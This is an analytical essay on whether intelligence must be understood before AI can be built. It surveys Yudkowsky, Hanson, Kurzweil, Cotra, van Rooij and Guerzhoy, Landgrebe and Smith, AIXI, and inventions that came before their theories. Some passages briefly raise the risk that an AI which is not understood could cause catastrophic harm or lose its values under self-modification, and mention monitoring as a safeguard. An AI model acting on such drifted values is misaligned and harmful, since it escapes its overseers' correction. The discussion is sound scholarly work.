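### "Artificial Addition"

In November 2007 Yudkowsky published *Artificial Addition*, a parable about people who can add but don't know how they do it. They evolved the ability, much as real people evolved sight, and nobody has discovered the rules of arithmetic. Their engineers build calculators by typing in addition facts one at a time, for numbers up to a hundred, so a user who enters two hundred plus two hundred gets an error message. Philosophers say the machines only simulate addition, and the best experts think it will take at least a century to build one that adds as well as a twelve-year-old.

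The rest of the story is an argument about what to do next, and each speaker stands for someone in the real debate about AI. One wants to store more facts. Others want a machine that learns by looking at sets of apples, or one that reads facts from the web. Someone suggests evolving an adding machine, and someone else wants arithmetic to "emerge" from the bottom up. A forecaster compares calculators with the brain's trillions of synapses and uses Moore's law to predict the breakthrough for a particular half-hour on 27 April 2031. Yudkowsky does not name Kurzweil, but the forecaster brings him to mind. The remaining speakers propose to scan a human brain neuron by neuron, or to train a neural network that will add without its creators understanding how.

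He criticises the sceptics just as harshly. One appeals to Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, and concludes that the brain must use quantum physics to add. Another thinks people will never know what arithmetic is because the problem is too hard.

All of them lack a procedure that children learn at school. A table of every sum of two numbers from 0 to 100 has 10,201 entries and doesn't cover sums involving 101. Someone who knows how to carry needs only the hundred sums of two single digits to add numbers of any length. Yudkowsky concludes that people will do almost anything to get around a gap in their knowledge except fill it. In his view, the builder who calls intelligence "emergent" and the sceptic who calls it "unknowable" have both failed to notice that they lack an insight they could gain.

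Yudkowsky expected readers to complain that he was drawing conclusions from fiction, so he added a real case. Suppose your burglar alarm goes off, which suggests a burglar. Then you hear that there was a small earthquake, which makes a burglar less likely. Standard logic cannot represent this, because a new fact never cancels a conclusion already proved. Researchers spent years inventing modified logics to handle such cases. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, solved the problem with graphical models, diagrams that connect causes to effects and attach probabilities to them. If burglaries and earthquakes each happen on one night in a thousand, independently, and each always sets off the alarm while nothing else does, then the alarm raises the probability of a burglary from 0.1 percent to about 50 percent. News of the earthquake brings it back down to 0.1 percent. Both results follow from the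 same rule of probability, without any modification for special cases.

Pearl's case is good evidence that an insight can make a hard problem much easier. Yudkowsky made a stronger claim when he wrote, "Until you know your idea will work, it won't", and called the arithmetic problem "unsolvable without its key". His parable does not establish this strong version of the objection for AI, because everyone knows that arithmetic has a short set of rules, whereas people disagree about whether intelligence does. Researchers have also since trained neural networks to add, which is one of the workarounds he mocked.

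Yudkowsky compared building without understanding to shooting blindfolded at a distant target. A reader commenting on *Artificial Addition* pointed out that a random shot is still more likely to hit than no shot. Another replied that AGI is "a William Tell target", where a near miss could be very unfortunate. This reply shifts the argument from whether a blind shot can succeed to what happens when it nearly does, which is the subject of the control version. Yudkowsky made a similar argument a year later.

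### Five ways to avoid understanding

In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a blog post from his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled a man asking him whether he was using neural networks. Yudkowsky replied, "I think emphatically not". The man thought it was wonderful that such networks solve problems without anyone knowing how. Yudkowsky told him that ignorance is a fact about the person who has it, so it cannot be what makes the networks work.

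He then listed five common proposals for building AI. Condensed, they are:

1. Calculate how many operations the brain performs each second, buy a supercomputer that performs as many, and run the best neural network algorithms on it.
2. Wait for the internet to become so large and complex that intelligence emerges from it.
3. Program in an enormous number of common-sense facts.
4. Scan the brain in enough detail to duplicate all its parts.
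5. Evolve an AI with a huge amount of computing power, since natural selection produced the brain.

Yudkowsky said that approaches such as duplicating the brain and simulating evolution let people convince themselves that they can build AI without knowing how intelligence works. But he added that this belief "is not necessarily false". He said both approaches "will eventually work" with enough time and resources, though evolution might take a computer the size of the Moon and the simulation of a quintillion planets.

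With this concession, Yudkowsky gives up the strong version and keeps the practical one. He had already made the same concession in the 2001 message, where he said that any profitable business already had enough hardware to start developing an AI if it knew what it was doing. People who did not know would probably need substantially more computing power than a human mind has. He thought he could evolve a mind within a week if he had a Moon made entirely of computing material.

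He did not extend the concession to the first proposal, a large computer running neural networks. Of the five proposals, this most resembles how developers build today's leading systems, although it leaves out the vast collections of text those systems train on.

Yudkowsky made the control version of the objection in the same post. He told the man that even if he could build an AI without understanding it, he "wouldn't be able to predict any kind of positive outcome from it". For all the man knew, it would go out and slaughter orphans. Yudkowsky gave a fuller reason that month in a comment on *Friendly Projects vs. Products*, another post in the debate. An AI that improves itself might rewrite its own code a billion times, and its basic values would have to survive every change. Those values would also have to be exactly right, since a single missing one could turn a utopia into a disaster.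 He thought both requirements called for new mathematics, and that testing could not replace it because a test predicts later behaviour only if later conditions resemble those of the test. Hanson asked why developers could not monitor AIs as they approached human level and slow down when needed.

*Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* also argues that AI researchers who could not explain how their programs would become intelligent had no better reason for hope than medieval alchemists, who had no good reason to expect a particular recipe to produce gold. This fits the practical version of the objection best, since it concerns which forecasts are justified more than what is possible. It also counts against confident pessimism. Yudkowsky complained that people who don't understand intelligence tend to conclude that it is intractable, when they have only learned that they are ignorant. The objection's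 second premise, that nobody understands intelligence and nobody will soon, is open to this complaint.

Neither essay defends the recognition version. The philosophers in the parable who insist that calculators only simulate addition come close to it, but Yudkowsky includes them to ridicule them.

### What Kurzweil told him, as he remembered it

Yudkowsky thought that Kurzweil was also avoiding the problem. In a 2008 comment, he recalled asking Kurzweil why he kept talking about modelling the human brain. By his account, Kurzweil said, in effect, that this way "we don't have to understand intelligence". Yudkowsky answered that building AI without understanding intelligence would always be the hardest way to do it. Kurzweil then said he talked about brain modelling because people were unwilling to believe that anyone could understand intelligence, and brain modelling clearly shows that AI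 is possible.

This account rests only on Yudkowsky's memory of a private conversation, and he marked his paraphrases with "in effect". It is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's public statements of 2006 and 2011, in which he treated understanding how the brain works as part of the plan.

The two accounts may be compatible. Kurzweil might have meant that nobody needs a general theory of intelligence if they can learn how one intelligent system works, which would still require understanding the brain. Or he might have been talking about how to persuade people, since a listener who doubts that a theory of intelligence is possible can still accept that a copy of a brain would think. The second reading matches the explanation Yudkowsky attributes to him. On either reading, the conversation is weak evidence that Kurzweil privately thought understanding unnecessary.

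Yudkowsky again made the practical version of the objection. He allowed that brain modelling might be technologically possible, but he challenged its supporters to name a system that anyone had copied part by part without learning how its higher levels worked. He also accused Kurzweil of using the assumption that AI will arrive through brain models to reassure people that AIs would be benevolent. That assumption may be a cautious way to argue that AI is possible, but nothing guarantees that the first AI will resemble a human brain.

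### Hanson: details and content

Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky about what understanding intelligence would involve. In a comment on *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, Hanson wrote that "some systems can just be a mass of details", and that mastering such a system means mastering the details. He said that anyone relying on future insights should ask how many they would need and how often such insights occur, and he did not find the record encouraging. Yudkowsky replied that people should first ask whether compact insights exist, and then, as a separate question, whether anyone will find them in a reasonable time.

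The day before, in a post called *Shared AI Wins*, Hanson had dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea that feeding raw data into "the right math-inspired architecture" could produce human-level intelligence. He thought a mind, like a cell, an ecosystem or a developed economy, needs a great deal of good content as well as a good structure. Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby wasn't an example of raw data entering the right architecture. Hanson answered that babies inherit a lot of information about which patterns to look for, and that parents direct their attention and tell them things. He said an AI would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage".

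In *Wrapping Up*, his post of 7 December, Hanson calculated that twenty deep insights that each made a system twice as effective would improve it by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. He thought even this would be "nowhere near enough" for a single project to race ahead of the rest of the world, the outcome Yudkowsky feared.

In a live debate with Hanson in 2011, Yudkowsky guessed that "about ten more insights" the size of Pearl's were missing, based on what cognitive scientists did and did not yet understand. He was sure that the number was more than one and fewer than a thousand. Hanson compared the mind to New York City, which is powerful because of everything in it, not because of its street plan. Yudkowsky pointed to chimpanzees, which have almost the same brain areas as people. He argued that a fairly small difference in design gave humans science, and that no amount of experience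 lets a chimpanzee catch up. Hanson thought that people were powerful mainly because they had accumulated culture, and that a group with slightly better brains, isolated in a forest, would still lose to everyone else.

Yudkowsky was once closer to Hanson's view. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he wrote that building an AI was not a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware", and that a true mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding.

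If Hanson is right that intelligence is mostly detail, there may be no compact theory of it, and the strong version of the objection requires something that does not exist. His view still seems to leave builders with the enormous job of mastering all those details, but a network can learn details in training that no person has listed or understood. "Pure fantasy" now looks too strong, since networks with fairly general designs have learned a great deal from huge collections of text. But people wrote that text, and learning from it is one way to acquire the human content that Hanson said an AI would need. Large language models depend on content more than Yudkowsky expected, and they absorb it with much less careful preparation than Hanson expected.

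### The 2025 answer

Yudkowsky and Soares published online answers to readers' questions alongside their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) responds to the objection that intelligence must be understood before it can be built. They reply that the field has come a long way by gradient descent, "a process that does not require humans to understand intelligence". Natural selection produced human intelligence without any understanding. Understanding may or may not help in practice, they write, but the idea that people need it to produce intelligence "doesn't hold water".

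The reply addresses the strong version of the objection. Natural selection is a counterexample to that version, though critics can still ask whether engineers could feasibly repeat what evolution did. The evidence from gradient descent covers only progress so far, so a further argument is needed to show that the same method will reach human-level intelligence. The reply also leaves the practical version open by saying that understanding "may or may not be helpful".

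They still think intelligence can probably be understood. Elsewhere in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that scientists once said life was beyond understanding. Lord Kelvin, one of the leading physicists of his day, was still writing of a "vital principle" in 1903. They also argue from the range of human skills. Bees have brains specialised for hives and cannot build dams, but humans, whose brains evolved when people were chipping stone axes, went on to design nuclear reactors. That would not have happened if every skill needed its own machinery, so there is probably some common pattern to discover.

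Some people with amnesia tell the same joke in the same words again and again, which suggests a repeatable process in the brain that researchers could in principle trace. None of this guarantees that anyone will understand a particular trained network. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that ChatGPT might remain hard to understand after decades of study, because the same behaviour could come from machinery scattered across a thousand places in the network. They compare it to a burning log, where chemists understand the fire even though nobody may ever be able to predict which ember will fly off first.

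They care about this mainly because of safety. They compare present-day AI to alchemy and think a mature science of intelligence, which they say is nowhere near, could let people work out how to make a superhuman AI safe. They say their warning holds even if such a science is impossible, because a machine that nobody could ever understand could still kill everyone.

### Did he change his mind?

Yudkowsky's readers argued about this in a 2023 discussion on LessWrong, the forum he founded, titled "When did Eliezer Yudkowsky change his mind about neural networks?" One comment linked to *Artificial Addition*.

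The case for a reversal rests mostly on that essay. In 2007 Yudkowsky wrote that an idea would not work until its author knew that it would, and he included training a network without understanding it among the foolish suggestions. In 2008 he was "emphatically not" using neural networks, and his list of ways to avoid the problem began with running them on a very large computer. In 2025 he cited the success of trained networks as proof that nobody needs to understand intelligence to make progress. A reader who used the earlier essays to predict which research would succeed would have expected the successful methods to fail.

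The case that Yudkowsky's view stayed the same begins with the 2001 message and the 2008 concession. In both he said that AI could be built without understanding intelligence, but that this would take a huge amount of computing power. He told Kurzweil that it was the most difficult way, which implies that it could work. Natural selection, half of the 2025 answer, was already the fifth item on the 2008 list, and he had already agreed that it would work. On this reading, the sweeping sentences in "Artificial Addition" were advice to researchers to fill the gap in their knowledge, because every attempt to go around it would be harder.

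The second account describes his general position better, but he did revise his view of neural networks. His 2008 concession was for a copied brain or a Moon-sized computer, whereas companies instead used gradient descent on machines they could afford. Ignorance may make the work harder, but by far less than he had suggested. His warning about control has changed much less. In 2008 he told a stranger that nobody could expect a good outcome from an AI they did not understand, and in 2025 he and Soares wrote that it would be "an extremely bad idea" to scale something like ChatGPT up to superintelligence.

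## Theoretical arguments: evolution and impossibility proofs

Yudkowsky and Soares's appeal to natural selection repeats an argument from the philosopher David Chalmers's "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010). Chalmers argued that evolution produced human-level intelligence mechanically, without a miracle, and that if evolution could do this, people can produce human-level AI before long. He concluded that they will, unless something prevents them. He took "before long" to mean within centuries, so he was not defending a date like Kurzweil's.

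Over hundreds of millions of years, natural selection turned small worm-like animals into animals with large brains, without any theory or foresight. So general intelligence can arise without a theory of intelligence.

Defenders of the strong version can reply that they were talking about human builders, who do not have a planet and a billion years to work with. Chalmers anticipated replies of this kind, such as that evolution might have needed a history too long and complex for anyone to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. But if either is true, building intelligence without a theory is still possible in principle and only impractical, which is the practical version of the objection. The argument then depends on how much luck and work evolution needed.

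### The selection effect

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Shulman and Bostrom examined the possibility that evolution produced intelligence on Earth by luck. Observers will always find that intelligent life arose on their own planet, however rarely that happens, because planets where it didn't arise have no observers. The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth therefore doesn't show, as people tend to assume, that it cannot be very hard to produce.

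Suppose the universe contains 10²² planets like Earth. If intelligence evolves on one in ten of them, observers live on 10²¹ planets. If it evolves on one in 10²⁰, they live on only a hundred. In both cases, all observers find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, so they cannot tell from that fact alone which case they are in.

This affects how many attempts engineers should expect to need, although a single success is still enough to refute the strong version. If intelligence evolves on one planet in a billion and they copied the process faithfully, they should expect to run it about a billion times before it worked.

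How far the selection effect weakens the argument depends on how people should reason from their own existence, which is disputed. On one view, your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. In the example, that would favour the easy case by 10¹⁹ to 1, which removes the problem. But this view also favours almost any theory that fills the universe with people, which many philosophers think is absurd. On a rival view, you should reason as if you were picked at random from whatever observers exist, so the easy case gets no such advantage from having more of them.

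Shulman and Bostrom also looked for evidence in the history of life on Earth. Octopuses, crows and elephants solve problems well, and their last common ancestor with humans had a far simpler brain. The selection effect guarantees only that observers will find one lineage leading to themselves, so the cleverness of these other lineages suggests that evolving a fairly capable brain is not extremely unlikely once animals have nervous systems. They provide less evidence about how likely the step from a crow or a chimpanzee to a human was, or how likely nervous systems were to evolve in the first place.

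The timing of human evolution gives some evidence about that last step. If a step is so improbable that it never happens on most planets, then on the few where it does, it usually takes a large share of the available time. The human and chimpanzee lineages separated only about six or seven million years ago, which is a small fraction of the history of animals. An extremely improbable step could have happened that quickly, but only by coincidence. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the objection from selection effects can be answered completely or in part, depending on which way of reasoning about observers is right.

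### What it would cost to rerun evolution

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation evolution had used. It was one of several biological quantities that she compared with the computation needed to train a transformative AI system. She counted the activity of all nervous systems since the first neurons appeared, about a billion years ago. For most of that time the typical animal was tiny, so she used figures suited to nematode worms, with about 10²¹ animals alive at once and each brain performing about 10⁴ operations a second. A billion years is roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, to the nearest power of ten that her rounding allows, so:

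10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Epoch AI, a group that tracks the computation used in AI, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest published figure for a single system. Evolution's total is about 2 × 10¹⁴ times larger. Closing that gap would take between 47 and 48 doublings, or about 95 years if computing power doubled every two years, as in the usual statement of Moore's law. According to *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, a wiki page on the Alignment Forum, Shulman and Bostrom similarly thought it would take more than a century of Moore's law to match the computing power of evolution.

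The energy needed puts this far out of reach. A current AI chip performs roughly 10¹² operations per joule. At that rate, 10⁴¹ operations would use as much electricity as the world now generates in nearly a billion years. The estimate leaves out the bodies and surroundings of the simulated animals, and it assumes that evolution would succeed on the first attempt.

So nobody is going to produce human-level AI by rerunning evolution on anything like present hardware. This supports the practical version of the objection only if training is no more efficient than evolution, and there are good reasons to think it is much more efficient. Natural selection favours animals that reproduce, whether or not they are intelligent. Many animals die through bad luck unrelated to their intelligence, and an animal's survival reveals very little about which of its genes helped.

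Gradient descent gets much more information from each trial than evolution does. Suppose an experimenter wants to know how slightly raising each of a network's trillion weights would change its error. Testing the weights one at a time would take about a trillion runs of the network. The calculation that developers use in training finds all trillion effects with about as much computation as three runs. This comparison exaggerates evolution's disadvantage, because evolution tests many genetic changes in parallel, but it still shows that a better search procedure can reduce the computation needed by an enormous factor. Developers also give their systems human text to learn from, which evolution did not have.

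Cotra's estimate based on a human lifetime is far smaller than her evolutionary one. If a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in its first thirty-two years. Grok 4's training is estimated to have used about 500 times as much. The lifetime figure is probably too low as a guide to training from scratch, because a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped. The lifetime and evolutionary figures differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, and neither establishes how much computation training a human-level network would require. Cotra gave the evolutionary figure only a tenth of the weight in her forecast.

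### Yudkowsky's criticism of biological estimates

Yudkowsky criticized Cotra's method in his 2021 dialogue, "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works". His main objection was that brains, evolution and AI systems use computation in different ways, so the amount one needs is no guide to how much another will need. He compared the method to reasoning about electrical power. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude from this that AGI will arrive when engineers learn to supply a computer with 20 watts.

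He also pointed to a 1988 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated the brain's computing power and projected that supercomputers would match it by about 2010. The supercomputers arrived roughly as Moravec expected, but human-level AI did not. Yudkowsky thought Cotra's more elaborate calculation had the same flaw.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that he valued the estimates mainly as loose bounds on the date. He did not expect developers to imitate evolution, but he would be surprised if people could afford as much computation as evolution had used and still had no way to build transformative AI. Cotra had also allowed for differences in efficiency. She used data on how neural networks improve with size and assumed that better methods would halve the required computation every two or three years.

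Karnofsky's reply is reasonable, although the selection effect makes the upper bound less secure than it looks. An upper bound also doesn't support critics who expect a long delay, because even if one method would take 10⁴¹ operations, a better one might take far fewer. Yudkowsky's criticism therefore weakens a late date derived from evolution about as much as it weakens Moravec's early date. To show that training takes too much computation, critics need evidence about training itself.

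### A proof that learning human-like behaviour is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claimed to have evidence of that kind. They say they have proved that no practical method of learning from data can produce a system with human-like cognition. If they are right, the cost of training grows so fast that the efficiency of gradient descent hardly matters.

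They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under much better conditions than any real developer. She can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors or irrelevant details. She can use any machine learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She also knows that a suitable program exists, because they grant that human thought is a kind of computation.

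Her task, which the authors call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program no longer than some limit K that behaves in a roughly human way. They set the standard very low. For a situation *s*, let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B*ₛ* the set of behaviours that a person might show. The program A has to satisfy:

probability that A(*s*) is in B*ₛ* ≥ |B*ₛ*| / |B| + ε

The fraction is the score that random guessing would get. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might show any of 10, guessing succeeds 1 percent of the time, and the program only has to beat that by a small margin ε. The margin may shrink as situations become more complicated, but not too quickly. Dr. Ingenia does not have to succeed every time, provided her chance of success is not negligible.

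In this branch of mathematics, a problem is tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, *n*, which here is the number of binary digits needed to describe a situation. When *n* is 100, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000 of them, while one that takes 2*ⁿ* needs about 10³⁰. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that AI-by-Learning is intractable. Like most results of this type, theirs relies on the widely held but unproved assumption that a large class of hard problems has no fast solution.

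The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives strings of binary digits, each labeled 0 or 1, and a promise that either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program predicts them noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable.

Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could give it the labelled strings as if they were situations and behaviours, then test the resulting program on new strings. If a perfect program exists, her method should find one that beats chance. If no short program can beat chance, her program won't either. By repeating this enough times, she could solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara showed is impossible. So no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.

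Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind". They call present systems decoys that look human-like only because nobody has tested them rigorously enough. They do not think a better theory would help engineers much, and they say that neither creating nor explaining minds can be automated. Their conclusion is therefore more pessimistic than the strong version of the objection, which implies that builders could succeed once they had the right theory.

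### Guerzhoy's rebuttal

A few weeks later, Guerzhoy (2024), a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argued in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof is about the wrong problem. Guerzhoy points out that the letter 𝒟 stands for two different things. In the informal description, 𝒟 is the distribution of human behaviour, meaning what people do in various situations. In the proof, 𝒟 can be any distribution from which a computer could quickly generate examples. The appendix requires Dr. Ingenia's method to work "regardless of the distribution".

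Hirahara's result shows that no fast method can learn every such distribution, but not that human behaviour is one of the unlearnable ones. Human behaviour is highly structured. Human chess moves, for example, mostly follow the rules of chess, so a learner can rule out most conceivable patterns before it starts.

Guerzhoy compares this to the problem in logic of deciding whether the statements in a formula can each be assigned true or false so that the whole formula is true. No known method does this quickly for every formula, but a fast method exists when each part of the formula mentions at most two statements. To show that a particular formula is hard, one has to examine that formula, because a class that contains hard cases can also contain easy ones.

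He also applies the proof to a task that computers can already do. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and a neural network learned to classify them well in 2012. Replacing "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels" leaves the mathematics of the proof unchanged, so the proof would also show that learning to label the photographs is intractable. It would even show that a computer cannot learn to tell light pictures from dark ones. Since computers do learn these things, either the formal problem does not capture what people mean by "intractable" or the proof does not establish its conclusion.

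Van Rooij and colleagues do place some limits on 𝒟. They assume that a computation generates human behaviour, and they allow that this computation may be fast. Guerzhoy answers that these limits exclude far too little. A cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can recover it from the output, is also fast to compute. Its outputs are a standard case of something that cannot be learned from examples, and nobody has shown that human behaviour resembles them.

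One way to repair the proof would be to find some part of human behaviour that is unlearnable in this way. People can carry out complicated procedures, such as scrambling messages. But they usually need pen and paper to do so, and if the training data include the written steps, the procedure may be much easier to learn. The data may also include computer code for it. A critic could remove all these clues and leave only the scrambled messages, but human-level AI doesn't require predicting those messages, since human codebreakers cannot do it either.

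The same assumption undermines the claim that the result is a minimum. Van Rooij and colleagues say a real developer's job must be at least as hard as Dr. Ingenia's because they made hers easier. Perfect data and a low standard do make her job easier, but requiring her method to work for every distribution makes it much harder. Nobody has shown that the simplifications outweigh this requirement.

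The broad conclusion is also difficult to reconcile with children, who learn to behave like the people around them from a limited number of examples. They can do this because, as Hanson told Yudkowsky, babies inherit information about which patterns to look for. They have a good "inductive bias", a tendency to prefer some patterns over others before seeing the evidence. Hirahara's theorem is consistent with this, because it does not rule out a learner that does well on human behaviour and badly on most other distributions. Guerzhoy notes that the design of image-recognition networks gives them an inductive bias suited to photographs. He does not claim to know whether anyone can find one good enough for general intelligence, which is an open question.

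Theorems of this kind are also hard to apply in practice, because they describe how the required computation grows as problems get larger but not the size at which it becomes impractical. A language model that guessed at random among 50,000 possible next words would be right about once in 50,000 tries, and existing models do far better than that on ordinary human text. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that such cases are simple, or that the models will fail on rarer ones, but the dispute would then be about how well particular systems perform, which their theorem cannot settle.

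### Landgrebe and Smith: minds as complex systems

Van Rooij and colleagues gave their engineer a perfect supply of examples to learn from. Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, deny that any such supply could exist. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* they argue that human-level AI is impossible for mathematical reasons. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their argument and replies to it. Condensed, it runs:

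1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
4. So human-level AI is impossible.

In Landgrebe and Smith's sense of the term, a complex system's behaviour depends on more than its last step or two, and averaging over many observations of the system loses information. Conversation is one of their main examples. What someone says at dinner may depend on a quarrel ten years earlier, and the next dinner will not repeat the pattern. They conclude that statistical learning cannot work for language, because "there is no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material".

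Step 2, that engineers must be able to model a mind before they can build one, is the objection's first premise in mathematical form. Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, rejects it. He distinguishes simulating a system (producing the same results by any method) from emulating it (reproducing its inner workings too). Most AI researchers want only to simulate. The results do not have to match a particular person's, because human abilities vary widely and a machine only has to fall within that range.

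Rapaport's other main reply is that "cannot" in step 3 could mean either that nobody currently knows how to model a complex system or that no future method could ever do so. Landgrebe and Smith need the second claim, but most of their evidence is for the first. They compare their result to Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. But Turing derived a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists, and Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable derivation. They say that modelling complex systems would take a bigger revolution in mathematics than the invention of calculus. They cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out such a revolution, which Rapaport calls an appeal to authority.

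They come closer to a mathematical argument when they say that the results of any approximate model of a complex system "will deviate exponentially from reality". This is true of many systems. If an error of one part in a million doubles every hour, it will be as large as the thing being measured within about twenty hours. Such growth is one reason weather forecasts fail after a week or two. But a simulated atmosphere that has drifted away from the real one still has plausible weather. In the same way, an imperfect copy of a brain might soon have different thoughts from the original and still think just as well. Building an intelligent machine doesn't require the accuracy needed to predict a particular person.

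Landgrebe and Smith also demand more reliability than people have. They say that self-driving cars would need the reliability of a mathematical proof, and that a language system with an inadequate model will miss puns and misjudge emergencies. Rapaport replies that people drive imperfectly, miss puns and sometimes freeze in emergencies. People also have to act on simplified pictures of the world, because nobody could take in all of it at once. He suggests that a machine may likewise need an incomplete model to act at all.

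Their own examples of complex systems include steam engines and computers, and Rapaport observes that people have built both. If engineers could build these without being able to model them completely, the brain's complexity does not by itself show that nobody can build a machine with similar abilities.

Landgrebe and Smith wrote that it was impossible "to even begin to collect" enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately to a whole conversation. That claim has held up poorly. Rapaport was already suggesting in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably did this, although he did not think it understood what it was saying. He doubted that statistical learning alone would produce human-level AI, and expected that researchers would have to combine it with programs that reason explicitly. That is a guess about which method will work, and it does not support Landgrebe and Smith's claim that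 human-level AI is impossible.

### AIXI: a theory that does not yield a machine

One existing mathematical theory of ideal intelligence does not tell engineers how to build an intelligent machine, though supporters of the objection tend to assume that the missing theory would. In 2000 Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, an imaginary agent that receives observations and rewards from its surroundings and chooses actions to maximize its total reward.

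AIXI treats every possible computer program as a guess about how its surroundings work. It discards the programs that disagree with what it has observed so far and gives each of the others a weight that depends on its length in binary digits:

weight = 2^(−length)

Shorter programs therefore get more weight, which makes precise the idea that simpler explanations are more likely. For each possible action, AIXI calculates the reward each program predicts, assuming that AIXI will choose its later actions in the same way. It multiplies each reward by the program's weight, adds the results and chooses the action with the highest total.

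Suppose AIXI has pulled a lever three times and received a reward each time. A program 10 digits long predicts that the lever will always give a reward. Another, 20 digits long, predicts that it will give three rewards and then stop. Both fit the evidence, but the first has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of the second. If these were the only two programs left, and pulling the lever carried only a small penalty, AIXI would pull it again.

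No computer can run AIXI. It would have to consider infinitely many programs, some of which run for ever without producing a prediction. Turing proved that no general method can identify all of those in advance, so AIXI's weighted total cannot be computed exactly. Hutter also defined a limited version that considers only programs up to a certain length and stops each one after a fixed time. But the work doubles with every binary digit added to the permitted length. With a limit of 100 digits, the agent would have to consider about 10³⁰ programs before each action. In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues built a much cruder approximation, which learned to play noughts and crosses and a simplified Pac-Man.

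AIXI is a counterexample to Feynman's statement that he did not understand what he could not create. Hutter can define AIXI exactly and prove theorems about it, but no one can create it.

A defender of the strong version could reply that AIXI is the wrong kind of theory. It defines the best possible choice for an agent with unlimited computing power, but does not explain how a brain with limited time and energy chooses well. Deutsch, for example, wants an account of how minds create new explanations, and AIXI starts with a list of every explanation. This criticism is fair, but it makes the strong version harder to state, because its defenders would then have to say that builders need a theory of how to get good results from limited computation and cannot find a workable method by experiment first.

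## Historical cases: technologies built before they were understood

AIXI is a theory that nobody can turn into a machine. People have often done the reverse, making useful machines, medicines and crops before anyone had a theory of them. These cases test the objection's first premise, that one must understand a thing to build it. Most of the builders knew something about what they were making, so it matters what each of them knew and what they lacked.

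### Five inventions that came before their theories

By 1712 Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a mine near Dudley in England. A jet of water condensed the steam in its cylinder, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston into the partial vacuum. Scientists had studied air pressure in the previous century, but nobody had a theory of how much work a given amount of heat could do. Sadi Carnot published the first analysis of an engine's maximum efficiency in 1824, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, gave thermodynamics roughly its modern form around 1850. Engineers had already greatly improved the engine by then. From 1811 the mines of Cornwall published monthly reports of how much water each engine raised per bushel of coal, so engineers could see which designs did best and copy them. Average performance roughly tripled by the 1840s.

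The Wright brothers began with a formula that gave wrong answers. Their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from:

lift = k × wing area × speed² × lift coefficient

The term k stands for the pressure of moving air, and the coefficient depends on the wing's shape and angle. The accepted value of k was 0.005, but the true value is about 0.0033, so the formula overstated lift by about 50 percent even when the coefficient was right. In late 1901 the Wright brothers built a wind tunnel and measured the lift and drag of up to 200 small model wings. They used the results to design their 1902 glider and flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903, although they could not explain why a curved wing produces lift. Martin Kutta had published part of the explanation in Germany in 1902, but the Wrights did not use it. Nikolai Zhukovsky gave a more general result in 1906,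 and Ludwig Prandtl completed a theory that designers could apply to real wings at the end of the First World War.

Vaccination grew out of a riskier practice, in which doctors deliberately infected people with smallpox through a cut in the skin. During Boston's epidemic of 1721, about 2 percent of the people infected this way died, compared with about 14 percent of those who caught the disease naturally. Edward Jenner, an English doctor, knew this practice and had heard that milkmaids who caught cowpox, a mild disease, did not get smallpox. In 1796 he infected a boy with cowpox and later with smallpox, and the boy stayed well. Jenner knew nothing of viruses or antibodies. Louis Pasteur and Robert Koch established the germ theory of disease decades later, and the first evidence for antibodies came in 1890.

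Edward Stone, an English clergyman, reported in 1763 that willow bark relieved fevers. Chemists traced the effect to a family of compounds, and in 1897 Felix Hoffmann of the German company Bayer made a pure form of one of them, aspirin. Bayer's chemists knew its structure but not how it relieved pain. In 1971 John Vane discovered that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain and inflammation.

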